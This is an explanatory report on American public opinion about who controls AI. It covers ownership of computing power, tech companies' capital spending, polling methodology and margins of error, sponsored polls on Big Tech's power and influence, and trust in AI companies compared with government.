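# Public opinion on who controls AI: concentrated power, the tech elite and the political backlash

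## Who controls AI, and how opinion about it is measured

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few companies or people hold the money, chips, models and political influence that decide how AI develops and what the rest of society can do with it. People express their opinions on the subject in polls, votes and street protests. Most of the evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026, and findings about Americans may not hold elsewhere.

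Big Tech usually means Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, though pollsters differ on which companies they include. An AI company is one that develops advanced AI models. It may be a Big Tech company or a newer firm such as OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The tech elite are the founders, chief executives and major investors of the largest technology and AI companies.

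### Four things "control" can mean

People who complain that a handful of companies control AI may mean quite different things, and someone can believe one version of the complaint and doubt the others.

The most physical form of control over AI is ownership of chips and data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into its equivalent in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on peak speed. The data miss some owners, so the 71% could be slightly off.

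Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up four companies' own guidance for capital spending in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January the total was about $640 billion, which is why older articles give lower numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion by taking the top of each range and adding Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI, since capital spending covers anything long-lived that a company buys. At Amazon, about $51 billion of the $79 billion in the third quarter went to the cloud business.

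OpenAI and Anthropic control leading AI models but rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data center and part of another from a competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

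Model makers are the AI companies whose products ordinary users deal with directly. In February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, but only 6% used Anthropic's Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Popularity is a poor guide to a company's importance in the industry, though. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand for AI that writes code was growing very fast.

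A single person can also control an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes while owning a much smaller part of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can outvote all the other shareholders combined, whereas other large companies may have thousands of shareholders, none of whom can decide anything alone. Wealth without votes gives weaker control. An investor can hold billions of dollars in shares and have no say over what a model will or won't do.

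Influence over government is the hardest of the four to measure. A photograph in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article shows technology chief executives meeting President Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026. The meeting is evidence of access, but it is much harder to establish whether access changed any decision, because the president may have wanted the same policy anyway.

A poll question about whether "tech companies have too much power" leaves respondents to decide what that means. One may be thinking of Zuckerberg and another of the data center being built outside town, but their answers are counted in the same percentage.

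### The general mood

Americans have become warier of AI while using it more. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organization, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the "more excited" share fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after ChatGPT was released. Since then the national figure has barely moved, but concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled over roughly the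 same period.

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 | Use ChatGPT, all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% |

Pew's question doesn't mention companies or the people who run them. Someone who fears for their job counts as concerned in the same way as someone who distrusts the tech elite, and 71% of adults now expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. So the trend is background to the question of control and doesn't prove that Americans object to concentrated power.

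### Who answers a poll

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone in the population. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe how Pew recruits the American Trends Panel, the standing group of adults it surveys about AI. People cannot volunteer for the panel. Pew picks households at random from the Postal Service's file of home addresses, which covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small payment, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join.

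An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often through an ad offering a reward. The pollster selects a sample from the pool and adjusts it to resemble the population. This costs much less, but it lets in people who only want the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents some trick questions. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had been to the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of four such questions. People who say yes to everything are a particular problem in polls about AI, where respondents are given a list of statements to agree with ("AI companies need more oversight") and their yeses are counted as opinions.

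In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, then compared the answers with government data on 28 subjects such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points, against 3.6 for the probability panels. Dramatic findings about young people and AI from opt-in polls therefore deserve extra suspicion.

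Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute that probability samples are still the better choice. They note that only two or three of every 100 people invited into the most rigorous US surveys answer, and argue that those few are unlikely to be just like the rest. Pew's response rate is similar. In its February 2026 survey, 87% of the panelists it contacted replied, but the rate falls to 3% after counting people who refused to join the panel or dropped out. Enns and Marshall also report that a costly probability survey one of them ran shortly before the 2020 election overstated Joe Biden's winning margin by more than 16 points. They object to Pew's 2021 comparison because its opt-in samples used simple quotas instead of the best methods available.

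Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, so they have a stake in the matter. Their argument about response rates still seems right, but it shows only that a random draw doesn't guarantee accuracy, not that opt-in panels are as good. The two sides also agree on a fair amount. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, accepts that the two kinds of poll may give similar results for what all adults think about a topic. The problems arise when polls measure young adults or rare behaviors and beliefs, such as support for political violence.

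Both kinds of pollster rely on weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 40% of a sample. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 1.5 (60 divided by 40) and each graduate a weight of about 0.67. If 60% of the non-graduates and 40% of the graduates are worried about AI, weighting raises the worried share from 48% to 52%, a majority.

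That correction works only if the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not. Enns and Marshall point out that less educated people who answer political surveys may be unusually interested in politics, in which case giving them more weight makes the sample less representative in its level of political interest. A poll about AI faces a similar risk if people with strong feelings about technology are more likely to reply, because pollsters have no census data on those feelings to weight by.

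### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which a poll's result would usually fall through the chance of sampling alone. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence at 95%: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 19 results in 20 would land within the margin of the true figure. Take 1,000 people, half of whom say yes. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. The margin is about 3 points either way, so 50% means somewhere from 47% to 53%.

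The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Estimates for small groups within a poll are therefore much less certain than those for the whole sample. If 200 of those 1,000 respondents are under 30, the margin for them alone is about 7 points.

Weighting widens the margin further. With 5,119 respondents the formula gives 1.4 points, but Gottfried and colleagues report 1.6 for Pew's February survey because they account for the weights. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that such effects can be substantial. Comparisons between two polls are even less certain, since both have sampling error. If each has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 2.5 (1.8 times the square root of 2). The rise from 50% concerned in 2025 to 52%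 in 2026 could therefore easily be noise, but the 15-point rise since 2021 is too large to be.

Strictly, the formula applies only to random samples. ABC News' *Sampling Error* states that nobody can calculate a margin of sampling error for an opt-in internet panel. Some opt-in pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which depends on a statistical model connecting the panel to the public. AAPOR's *Understanding a credibility interval* advises readers not to rely on it as they would on a margin of error.

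Election results show how much larger polling errors are than the published margins suggest. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. If sampling were the only source of error, about 5% of the polls should have missed by more than their theoretical margin. About 23% did, and Morris concludes that a reported margin of 3 points is closer to 6 in practice. Part of the excess comes from problems specific to elections, such as predicting who will vote, so the doubling may not apply exactly to polls about AI. There is also no official count of how many Americans think AI companies are too powerful, so a large error in a poll on that question might never be detected.

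### Bias that the margin leaves out

A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for a slanted question. If the wording pushes 5% of people toward yes, it will affect about 5% of respondents in a sample of 1,000 or 100,000, so the larger poll will look more precise without being any less biased.

Changes in wording can create false trends. A footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives the exact questions and results for June, shows that the 2021 question about concern began by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. Later versions dropped the description. The change seems not to have mattered much, since 37% were concerned in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, when the new wording was first used. The big jump in concern came afterwards, with the question unchanged.

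The order of the answer options also matters, because inattentive people in online surveys tend to choose those near the top of the list, as Mercer explains. Pew therefore varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first. Question order can affect answers too. A respondent who has just answered five questions about scams and deepfakes is in a different frame of mind from one who has just answered five about medicine.

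The answer options a survey offers may be the most important thing to check. When Pew asked in June what AI would do to the number of jobs, it offered "not sure", and 14% chose it. Its question about concern over AI had no such option, and only 1% gave no answer, but 37% chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". A forced-choice question without that middle option would have made those 37% pick a side, and the concerned share could have been anywhere from 52% to 89%. When a question has no "don't know" option, people who had never considered the matter before the survey still give an opinion, and the published percentage doesn't show how weakly they hold it.

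Sponsorship can also skew a poll. A sponsor with a stake in the answer can get a favorable result without faking anything, simply by choosing the wording. The same people may well say yes when asked whether Washington should "protect families from powerful AI companies" and no when asked whether it should "add rules that could slow American innovation". A sponsor can also ask ten questions and publish only the three most helpful results. Reading the full questionnaire helps readers spot both practices. Even Pew holds some questions back for later release, but its June document marks where it has done so, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

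### Holding an opinion and acting on it

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Most AI polls instead measure which side people take. Imagine a district where 70% of voters want stricter rules for AI companies, but almost all of them rank the subject tenth among their concerns, well behind prices and health care. A candidate could ignore them with little risk of losing votes. In a second district, where 10% of voters cared enough about the issue to switch parties, the candidate would have to listen, though a poll on the policy alone might show the first district as more hostile to AI. To measure salience, pollsters have to ask people to name the most important problem in their own words, or to rank AI against other issues, because a question about AI alone makes respondents think about it before they answer.

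What people tell pollsters they will do also needs discounting. In Pew's 2021 comparison, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who join survey panels are more civic-minded than other Americans. For the same reason, surveys of these panels probably overstate how many Americans would write to a senator about AI or attend a hearing on a data center.

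The word "backlash" is therefore better kept for organized or electoral action against AI or its makers than used for negative answers in a poll. People can dislike a technology and do nothing about it, or use it every day because a job or a course requires it. In Pew's 2026 surveys, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, and 61% used ChatGPT.

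## Polls that ask whether technology companies have too much power

Most Americans tell pollsters that technology companies have too much power. In five US polls since 2023 that asked directly, the share who said so ranged from 61% to 78%. But only two of the five questions mention AI, and groups with a stake in the answer paid for at least three of the polls.

### Power over AI

The earliest of the five appears in *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. The survey firm SSRS polled 1,006 adults for the group between September 8 and 11, 2023, and asked half of them the question about power. The question first stated that Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft "dominate artificial intelligence", then asked respondents to choose between two views. Three quarters chose the view that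 these companies have more power than they should and that the country should stop them "from controlling all aspects of AI". One quarter chose the view that the companies' dominance is okay because they can offer better services. About 500 people answered, so the margin of error is around 5 points.

Several features of the question favor the first answer. People who had never wondered who controls AI learned from the question that four companies dominate it. The first view also combines two claims, and the second is easy to accept because someone who is happy for Google to have a large AI business may still not want it to control "all aspects" of the technology. The question also had no "don't know" option. The 75% is therefore better evidence of how people react to hearing that AI is concentrated than of what they thought before the survey. Vanderbilt comes close to saying this in its own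 summary, which describes Americans as concerned "when" they learn about the concentration.

Most of the poll's policy questions also opened with an argument. After reading that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had "captured the market for processing power", 76% agreed that big tech companies should be regulated as public utilities and required to give small businesses equal access and charge uniform prices. Support for a publicly run technology hub was 76% when the question presented it as a way to solve public problems, and 73% when it presented the hub as a competitor to private AI companies. Offered a choice between a public hub and paying big tech for access to AI, 81% picked the hub, but that option began by calling the companies "too powerful". Vanderbilt has no product to sell, but it favors these policies, and its report describes the alternative as "further entrenching the status quo".

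Two years later, the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked a milder question. In Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025), 59% of voters said that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters online on July 23–24, 2025, with a reported margin of error of 3.1 points. A Google shareholder could agree with that statement and welcome it, so the 59% doesn't show how many voters object. Napolitan shows the full results only to members, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 41% thought users gain more and how many were unsure. The unsure group may well be large, since 36% were not sure when the same survey asked whether AI is a serious threat to national security.

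### Influence in Washington

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of Big Tech, paid the polling company Morning Consult to survey 1,800 registered voters on December 17–19, 2025. When asked "Do you think tech companies have too much influence in Washington?", 61% said yes, 19% said no and 20% were not sure, with a margin of error of 2 points (Tech Oversight Project, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

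That question is short, neutral in tone and has no premise, but it came late in the questionnaire. By then respondents had judged seven statements about AI, five of which described harms such as lost jobs. They had also rated Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and read about a White House dinner for technology leaders and an executive order restricting state AI laws. At least some of this probably affected their answers.

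The question about the dinner offered both a favorable and an unfavorable interpretation. Forty-two percent of voters said such events let technology companies "exert undue influence on policymakers", while 35% said they let policymakers hear the concerns of private industry. The same voters said by three to one that tech companies have too much influence, but they were much more divided about this actual case of access to policymakers.

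Fifty-seven percent said states should be able to pass their own AI laws, while 24% said they should not, "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations". Fifty-four percent thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put tech companies' interests first, while 26% thought it did what was best for the country. Forty-nine percent said Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policy, compared with 13% who said government agencies, 7% who said consumers and families, and 6% who said workers.

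The Tech Oversight Project, the sponsor, made several of these results sound stronger in its press release, *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026). The question had asked about "tech companies", but the release said 61% believe that "Big Tech" has too much influence. It described the 49% who said Big Tech benefits most as believing that Trump is doing its bidding, although a policy can benefit a company without having that purpose. It also said 45% of voters believe AI will make the economy worse, when they had only disagreed that AI will improve it, and people who expect no change could also disagree. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* repeated the release's version of the 45% result.

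Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, got a higher figure when it asked about AI specifically. It surveyed 2,257 likely voters through web panels on November 24–25, 2025. In the results, published as *National AI Toplines* (2025), 78% said large technology companies have "too much influence over AI policy", 6% said they do not have enough and 15% were not sure. Voters who thought the companies had about the right amount of influence could only choose "not sure". Demand Progress was fighting a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and much of the questionnaire tested arguments about it. When asked directly, 52% wanted states to be able to make their own AI laws and 35% did not.

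TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, polled on the same dispute that month and got a very different headline result. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69% of voters consider a single national standard important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies". The question appeals to suspicion of large companies to win support for a policy that large AI companies have also sought. A voter could easily tell TechNet that a national standard is important and tell Tech Oversight that states should keep their powers, since neither question covers what happens when the two conflict.

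### Big Tech against big government

In June 2026, Fox News asked registered voters whether big government or big technology companies were the greater threat to the country's future. They chose Big Tech by 52% to 47%, according to *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Between June 12 and 15, two firms, one run by a Democrat and the other by a Republican, interviewed 1,002 voters drawn at random from a national voter file. The margin of error was 3 points.

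The five-point lead is too small to show which side is really ahead. The 3-point margin applies to each percentage separately, and the lead is less certain than either, because a voter who switches sides lowers one figure and raises the other. For two answers to the same question, the margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Here p₁ + p₂ is 0.99 and the square of the difference is 0.0025, which leaves 0.9875. Dividing by 1,002 and taking the square root gives 0.0314, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a little over 0.06. The lead is therefore 5 points give or take 6, so Big Tech could be 11 points ahead or 1 point behind. If voters were split exactly evenly, a poll of this size would still show one side ahead by five points or more about one time in nine. Weighting probably makes the real margin slightly wider.

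Fox Business' *Voters optimistic about economy, divided on Trump's tariffs* reported that in a June 2019 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 58% chose big government and only 35% chose big technology companies. By 2026, government's 23-point lead had become a 5-point deficit, a swing of 28 points. The margin of error is about 6 points for each year's lead, which combine to about 8.5 points for the swing, so chance can't plausibly account for the change.

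A change in method might explain a little of the increase. Everyone in the 2019 poll spoke to an interviewer by phone, whereas 257 people in the 2026 poll answered online after getting a text message. That may be why 7% picked neither side in 2019 and only 1% did in 2026. But even if all of that 7% had picked Big Tech, its 2019 share would have been 42%, still 10 points lower than in 2026.

Views of government also depend on who is running it. In June 2021, after Joe Biden became president, a Fox News poll found that 82% of Republicans said the federal government had too much power, up from 69% in 2019. Among Democrats, the share fell from 63% to 54%. Donald Trump was president during both the 2019 and 2026 polls, so a change of party in the White House doesn't explain the swing between them.

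It is much less clear whether AI explains the swing. Fox points out that the 2019 poll came three years before ChatGPT, and one of its pollsters, Chris Anderson, says voters are asking whether rapid growth has put too much power in institutions that escape public accountability. But opinion of the companies had started to sour before ChatGPT existed. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of voters who said Google had too much power rose from 48% to 55%. The share rose from 43% to 52% for Apple and from 45% to 51% for Amazon, but barely changed for Facebook, which was already at 61%. Because there are only two readings of the threat question, seven years apart, nobody can say how much of the swing happened after ChatGPT's release.

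A poll that asks people to choose between two threats also can't show how worried they are about either. Someone who has become less afraid of government may switch their answer to Big Tech without liking it any less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a poll that asked about each separately. Of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October 2026, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's interest on data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government. That supports the order in Fox's result, at least on data centers.

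Answers to Fox's other questions suggest that the power of companies isn't what first comes to mind when voters think about AI. When describing AI, 14% called it innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea, and 10% said they were afraid of it or that it was dangerous. Five percent mentioned jobs. None of the categories Fox lists is about who controls AI, although some people who called it dangerous may have had that in mind. Many people evidently see Big Tech as a threat to the country but don't feel controlled by the technology they use themselves. In the poll, 79% felt that they control technology and 20% that it controls them, about the same as nearly 30 years ago.

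### Using antitrust law

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* describes a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults from July 6–13, 2026, with a reported margin of error of 3.2 points. Seventy-one percent said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power, and 2% said too little. YouGov also asked about antitrust laws, which let governments block mergers, forbid some business practices and occasionally break companies up. Sixty-eight percent supported using existing laws against tech companies, with 3% opposed, and 67% supported strengthening them, with 4% opposed.

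The results are lopsided, but almost three in ten people took no side on each antitrust question. Many Americans presumably have no settled view of antitrust law, and a debate in which companies made their case could push some of them toward opposition or support.

The Little Tech Association, a new group of about 200 smaller technology companies, paid for the survey. Its founding members and largest funders are Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, Proton, Replit and Yelp. Some would gain directly from action against Big Tech, since Proton's email service competes with Gmail and Yelp competes with Google for restaurant searches. The group also has an interest in AI policy, and had just urged the US not to ban access to Chinese open-source models. The answers don't seem to reflect hostility to technology itself, as 72 percent of respondents had used AI in the previous three months, and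 more than three in five of those users had a positive experience.

Questions about breaking companies up get less consistent results. In Fox's 2021 poll, 53% of voters favored breaking up Facebook and 46% favored it for each of Amazon, Apple and Google. Vanderbilt gave respondents an argument for each side in its 2023 poll, and 68% favored breaking up "the big AI companies". The argument in favor mentioned safety, competition and opportunities for small businesses. The argument against was that the companies say they can provide better services if they have more control. The companies could make a stronger case, for instance that a break-up would help Chinese competitors.

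Trade groups that oppose break-ups have published their own polls. TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025), based on 2,020 registered voters in April 2025, concludes that Americans don't support government efforts to break up American tech companies. The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 2,880 likely voters for NetChoice on April 3–9, 2026. NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) reports that only 13% think "breaking up large American companies" should be a top priority for the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law. It ranked last among the priorities tested.

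NetChoice's 13% and the Little Tech Association's 68% can both be accurate, because a person may support antitrust cases against Google and still think the commission should deal with prices first. NetChoice's question gives some indication of how much break-ups matter to voters, but very little of whether they would object to one. NetChoice's finding that 89% agreed antitrust laws should apply equally to all companies is close to meaningless. The group takes this as a rejection of targeting particular tech businesses, but someone who wants Google broken up could also agree, on the grounds that any other company with Google's market share should get the same treatment.

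### Comparing the questions

Pew Research Center provides a check on the sponsored polls. In *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, St. Aubin (2026) reports that 69% of adults said in June 2026 that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. Pew surveyed 3,488 members of its randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). Pew's answer options included "about the right amount". The Little Tech Association's survey, conducted a week or two later, got 71%.

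| Poll | Date | Sample | What the question was about | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | September 2023 | About half of 1,006 adults | Big tech's power over AI, after a premise | 75% too much, 25% dominance is okay |
| Napolitan News Service | July 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether AI gives more power to its makers or its users | 59% makers |
| Demand Progress | November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Large tech companies' influence over AI policy | 78% too much, 6% not enough, 15% not sure |
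| Tech Oversight Project | December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | Tech companies' influence in Washington | 61% too much, 19% not too much, 20% not sure |
| Fox News | June 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | The greater threat to the country's future | 52% Big Tech, 47% big government |
| Pew, in St. Aubin | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Social media companies' power in politics | 69% too much, 22% about right, 6% not enough |
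| Little Tech Association, in Axios | July 2026 | 1,275 adults | Power of Big Tech companies and their chief executives | 71% too much, 2% too little |

Some of the differences in the table come from the answer options. Vanderbilt's 2023 poll, which found 75% concerned, made everyone choose a side, while one in five of the Tech Oversight Project's respondents in 2025 said they weren't sure. Leaving those people out raises the Tech Oversight Project's figure from 61% to 76%, so the two polls don't show that concern fell. Demand Progress's figure of 78% might well have been lower if its poll had offered "about right", which 22% chose in Pew's survey.

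Sponsors may have added a few points in some polls, but they don't seem to have created the majority who say technology companies have too much power. Pew has nothing to gain from the answer and found much the same level of discontent. Pew didn't test whether people think the same about AI companies. Social media and AI overlap, since Meta and Google own large social media platforms as well as AI models. But OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly known for AI, and Microsoft and Amazon for software and shopping.

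People who complain about "tech companies" or "Big Tech" probably don't have the newer AI companies in mind. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters which of ten listed companies they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 54% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI. Few people seem to have picked names at random, since only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented.

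More than half of voters therefore could not have been thinking of Anthropic by name when they answered a question about Big Tech. They may have been thinking of Amazon's treatment of its workers or of what Instagram does to teenagers. The Tech Oversight Project's release lists OpenAI among the Big Tech companies, alongside Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, but the voters had not said it was one. The Vanderbilt and Demand Progress questions name AI, so they are more direct evidence that people object to the companies' power over it. However, of the "too much power" questions, these two also gave respondents the least room to disagree.

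### Agreement between the parties

Republicans and Democrats give very similar answers to most of these questions. In Vanderbilt's poll, 76% of each party chose the view that big tech companies should not have so much power, along with 72% of independents. Demand Progress found that 74% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 81% of independents say the companies have too much influence over AI policy. In Pew's survey, the figures for social media companies were 71% among Republicans and 69% among Democrats, counting independents who lean toward each party. Each party's share of a sample is small enough that gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

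The parties were further apart in 2020 than in 2026. *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (Pew Research Center, July 2021) reported that majorities of both parties thought major tech companies had too much power in the economy, but Republicans were more critical of social media companies. In a 2020 Pew survey, 89% of conservative Republicans and 74% of other Republicans said social media companies had too much power, compared with 68% of liberal Democrats and 60% of other Democrats. The overall share must therefore have been between 74% and 89% for Republicans and between 60% and 68% for Democrats. By 2026 the Republican share had fallen to 71% and the Democratic share had risen slightly to 69%.

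In those years, many Republicans believed that the platforms suppressed conservative opinions. In Fox's 2021 poll, only 19% of Republicans trusted social media companies to make fair decisions about what people post, compared with 37% of Democrats. Someone who has held that grievance since 2020 and someone who dislikes the technology chiefs' closeness to Trump would both now answer "too much power", but they might want different things done about it.

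Opinion divides once a question brings in the government. Fox found Republicans and independents split over whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat, so Big Tech's narrow overall lead came mainly from Democrats. Very conservative voters chose big government by 11 points. In Vanderbilt's poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans supported having a federal agency regulate AI.

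Vanderbilt also asked twice about giving the government its own team of AI experts. The first time, 86% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were in favor. The second time, Vanderbilt added the objection that government is "already too big and bloated" and offered private contractors as the alternative. Democratic support for government experts was still 82%, but Republican support dropped to 44%, even though Vanderbilt also warned that contractors would charge high fees and serve their own interests. Support for breaking up the big AI companies, which would less obviously require a larger government, was 71% among Democrats and 67% among Republicans.

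## Polls on trust in AI companies, their chiefs and the alternatives

Few Americans trust AI companies to make the big decisions about AI, but not many more trust the government to. Which one people trust more depends largely on the task the poll asks about.

### Who should make the decisions

Anthropic, itself an AI company, commissioned the largest poll on the subject. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% said they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops and how people use it, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). These figures add up to 117%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one.

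Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference probably comes from weighting, because Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population.

Either figure makes the poll look more exact than it is. YouGov drew the sample from its opt-in panel, and even a large sample from such a panel can be biased. The 5.8-point average error that Pew found in opt-in samples is nearly ten times the margin Anthropic reports. YouGov may do better than the panels Pew tested, but Anthropic weighted its results only by state, age, gender, education and race, which doesn't correct for a panel with unusual politics or interest in technology. An error of five or six points could put AI companies level with the federal government, but it couldn't plausibly close the 28-point gap between the companies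 and independent experts.

Anthropic also has a stake in the results. It follows them with its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing of the most advanced models, and the public's distrust of companies and preference for independent experts help its case. But the 15% is embarrassing for AI companies, so one would have no obvious reason to invent it.

Independent experts have an advantage over everyone else on the list because the phrase doesn't name an actual body, so people can imagine whichever experts they like. "The federal government", by contrast, brings to mind a particular president and Congress. Even so, 57% of respondents did not say they trusted independent experts.

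People can trust AI companies and still want the government involved. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on the list, including AI companies, more than other people did. Among them, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample.

### Who does the job well

Respondents trusted AI companies more than government in a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, 2026. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports net trust, the share who trust a person or institution minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, state and local government −22 and the federal government −28. Only respondents themselves (+16), their family members (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

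Morning Consult had asked about using AI responsibly, whereas Anthropic asked about making decisions. Someone might well think OpenAI handles AI more competently than a government department would and still not want OpenAI to write the rules. AI companies also scored much higher among people earning $100,000 or more (+11) than among those earning under $50,000 (−22).

Pew Research Center (2026) also found more confidence in companies than in the government. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 randomly recruited adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate it effectively. The five answers ran from "a great deal" to "none", and people could also say they weren't sure. Eight percent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies, and another 25 percent had some. The figures for the government were 5 percent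 and 20 percent.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) combines the two lowest answers, "not too much" and "none". On that measure, 59% lack confidence in companies and 67% in the government. The eight-point gap is too large to be chance, but only the government question was about effectiveness. A person who thinks members of Congress mean well but act far too slowly would therefore have to give the government a low rating.

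The company figure was also 59% in 2024, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
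| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

The margin of error for each party in 2026 was a little over 2 points. If it was similar in 2024, a change of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. All four party changes are at least twice that.

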